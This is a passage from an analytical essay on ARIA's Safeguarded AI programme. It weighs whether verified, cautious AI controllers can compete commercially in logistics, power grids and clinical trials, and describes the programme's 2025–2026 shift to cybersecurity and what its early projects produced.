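The game assumes that an accident destroys everything for both players, so even a selfish player has a strong reason to avoid one. But the harm from a parcel carrier's faster picking rate falls mostly on workers, and a carrier that loses a contract gets no share of the winner's profit.

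Suppose two carriers compete and neither bears any of the hidden harm. The loser gets 10% of what the winner gets, whatever methods they use, and if only one carrier holds back, it has a 5% chance of winning. Holding back still reduces value by only 0.8%.

| Carrier's own choice | Rival holds back | Rival optimizes fully |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Optimizes fully | 0.95 | 0.55 |

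Each carrier loses less than 1% of its payoff if both hold back, but a carrier that holds back alone loses about three quarters. Full optimization is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the small loss to the industry from joint restraint doesn't give a single firm a reason to hold back.

The 5% chance of winning is too pessimistic for most customers, who also care about reliability and may not notice a small price difference. It is more realistic for a large contract that goes to the lowest bidder.

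The formula for α also assumes that a player survives the ten years. In Dalrymple's example, most of the 66% comes from returns after the tenth year. The thin-margin carrier from the parcel example would lose all its profit if its costs rose by 4.2%. If it went bankrupt in the third year, later returns would be worthless to it.

### Who can afford to hold back

A monopoly grid operator is in the strongest position to bear the cost of caution. Red Eléctrica could pass the cost of its extra gas plants on to consumers because they had no other national grid to switch to. Such an operator risks spending too much on caution, so outside reviews like Ofgem's matter.

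Some companies that sell services to the grid do compete, such as aggregators, which pool electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries and sell their combined flexibility. PSAL Oxford, the university group that led the programme's project on such devices, says in *ARIA SAGEflex* that a lack of safety guarantees has kept operators and aggregators from adopting a promising AI method. If that is right, a guarantee could give an aggregator access to a market closed to uncertified AI. Of these cases, this one best supports the programme's claim that safety can pay.

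A drug company running a trial has less freedom than the grid operator but more protection from competition than the carrier. CTTI's *AI Workgroup Meeting 5 Summary* (2025) reports that trial sponsors at a Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative discussion wanted tools that would let them start studies faster, but also insisted on human oversight, careful control of changes and thorough validation. Regulators at the meeting asked how existing validation methods could cover AI agents. Rules that apply to every sponsor place similar burdens on competing companies, so caution need not put any one of them far behind.

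Delay can still be expensive. If a drug will earn £1 million a day once on sale and its patent expires on a fixed date, a cautious design that adds 30 days to the trial costs the company £30 million in sales. A company can afford that for a very profitable drug, but a small one might run out of money before the trial ends.

A carrier would want proof that its rivals were holding back too. Dalrymple hoped that players could check one another's proof certificates for this. A quantilizer's draws are harder to check, as with the electricity bids. But some of the certificates he describes record a randomized calculation, and a checker can compare the random numbers used in it with a public source. A similar record might show that a carrier had drawn its routes honestly, if the carriers had also agreed on the base distribution.

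### The move to cybersecurity

ARIA began to change the programme in late 2025. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organization to develop the machine learning. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped selecting a recipient. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the capabilities he needed would soon arrive without a dedicated team. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been successful.

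ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which would have given about £8 million to two to four teams, each to build a proof of concept and then a product that operators could use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the physical applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. This strategy depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this possibility was no longer realistic. It moved the focus to cybersecurity because the need there seemed most urgent.

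Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use internet connections instead of dedicated wires, and AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. He also expected software to give faster feedback than physical systems.

In May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which confirms that the £18 million went to the programme's modelling and verification tools. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely, so she puts more weight on making society resilient. The lower chance of agreement weakens the case for restraint in the two-player game, where holding back benefits a player only if they expect their rival to do the same.

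ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In its 2024 call, it had left verified software out of the applications work because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA also described software as a simpler case, in which the specification contains the necessary model of the world. A proof about a power grid needs a separate model of the grid's lines, generators and weather, and that model might be wrong about any of them. Success with software would therefore be little evidence of how much hidden harm the bounds would miss in a physical system.

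Ammann still expects the work to extend to physical systems such as energy, transport and supply chains as the tools mature. Engineers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one system. She is considering another call for applications in 2027, but the programme is due to end that year.

The published reasons for the changes do not include poor performance by verified controllers, so the cancellation is not evidence against the original claim that such systems can compete.

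### What the first projects produced

Nine teams took part in the first phase of the applications work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had set aside £5.4 million for that phase and let the existing projects run to their scheduled end. The projects mainly had to find out what users needed, collect data and write test problems, so they were unlikely to settle whether verified AI could outperform its competitors.

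SAGEflex, the grid project, ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page. PSAL Oxford lists two results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a method for coordinating large numbers of flexible devices that accounts for uncertainty and network limits. The other is a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by quickly changing their processors' power limits. The group's summary does not compare the cost or safety of either approach with that of an ordinary controller.

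The logistics team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of supply processes, and identified promising uses for the technology. Dei Vilkinsons (2026), HASH's founder, says in *Safeguarded AI* that the company has been developing and testing systems with chemical and pharmaceutical firms. He gives no figures for savings or reliability, and he has a commercial interest in attracting more partners.

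Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a project with the Oxford computer scientist Nobuko Yoshida's research group to develop safe and reliable AI for designing trials. The work was just starting, so the announcement contains no results.

By testing a verified controller in a real supply chain, the cancelled phase could have shown how much the proof requirement reduces performance, how often the backup has to take over, and whether the operator keeps using the system after the public funding ends. Several years of inspections could also have revealed some of the wear or other harm that the model left out. Measuring the value of mild optimization would still have required a further trial, with a quantilizer running inside the same verified bounds as the full optimizer.
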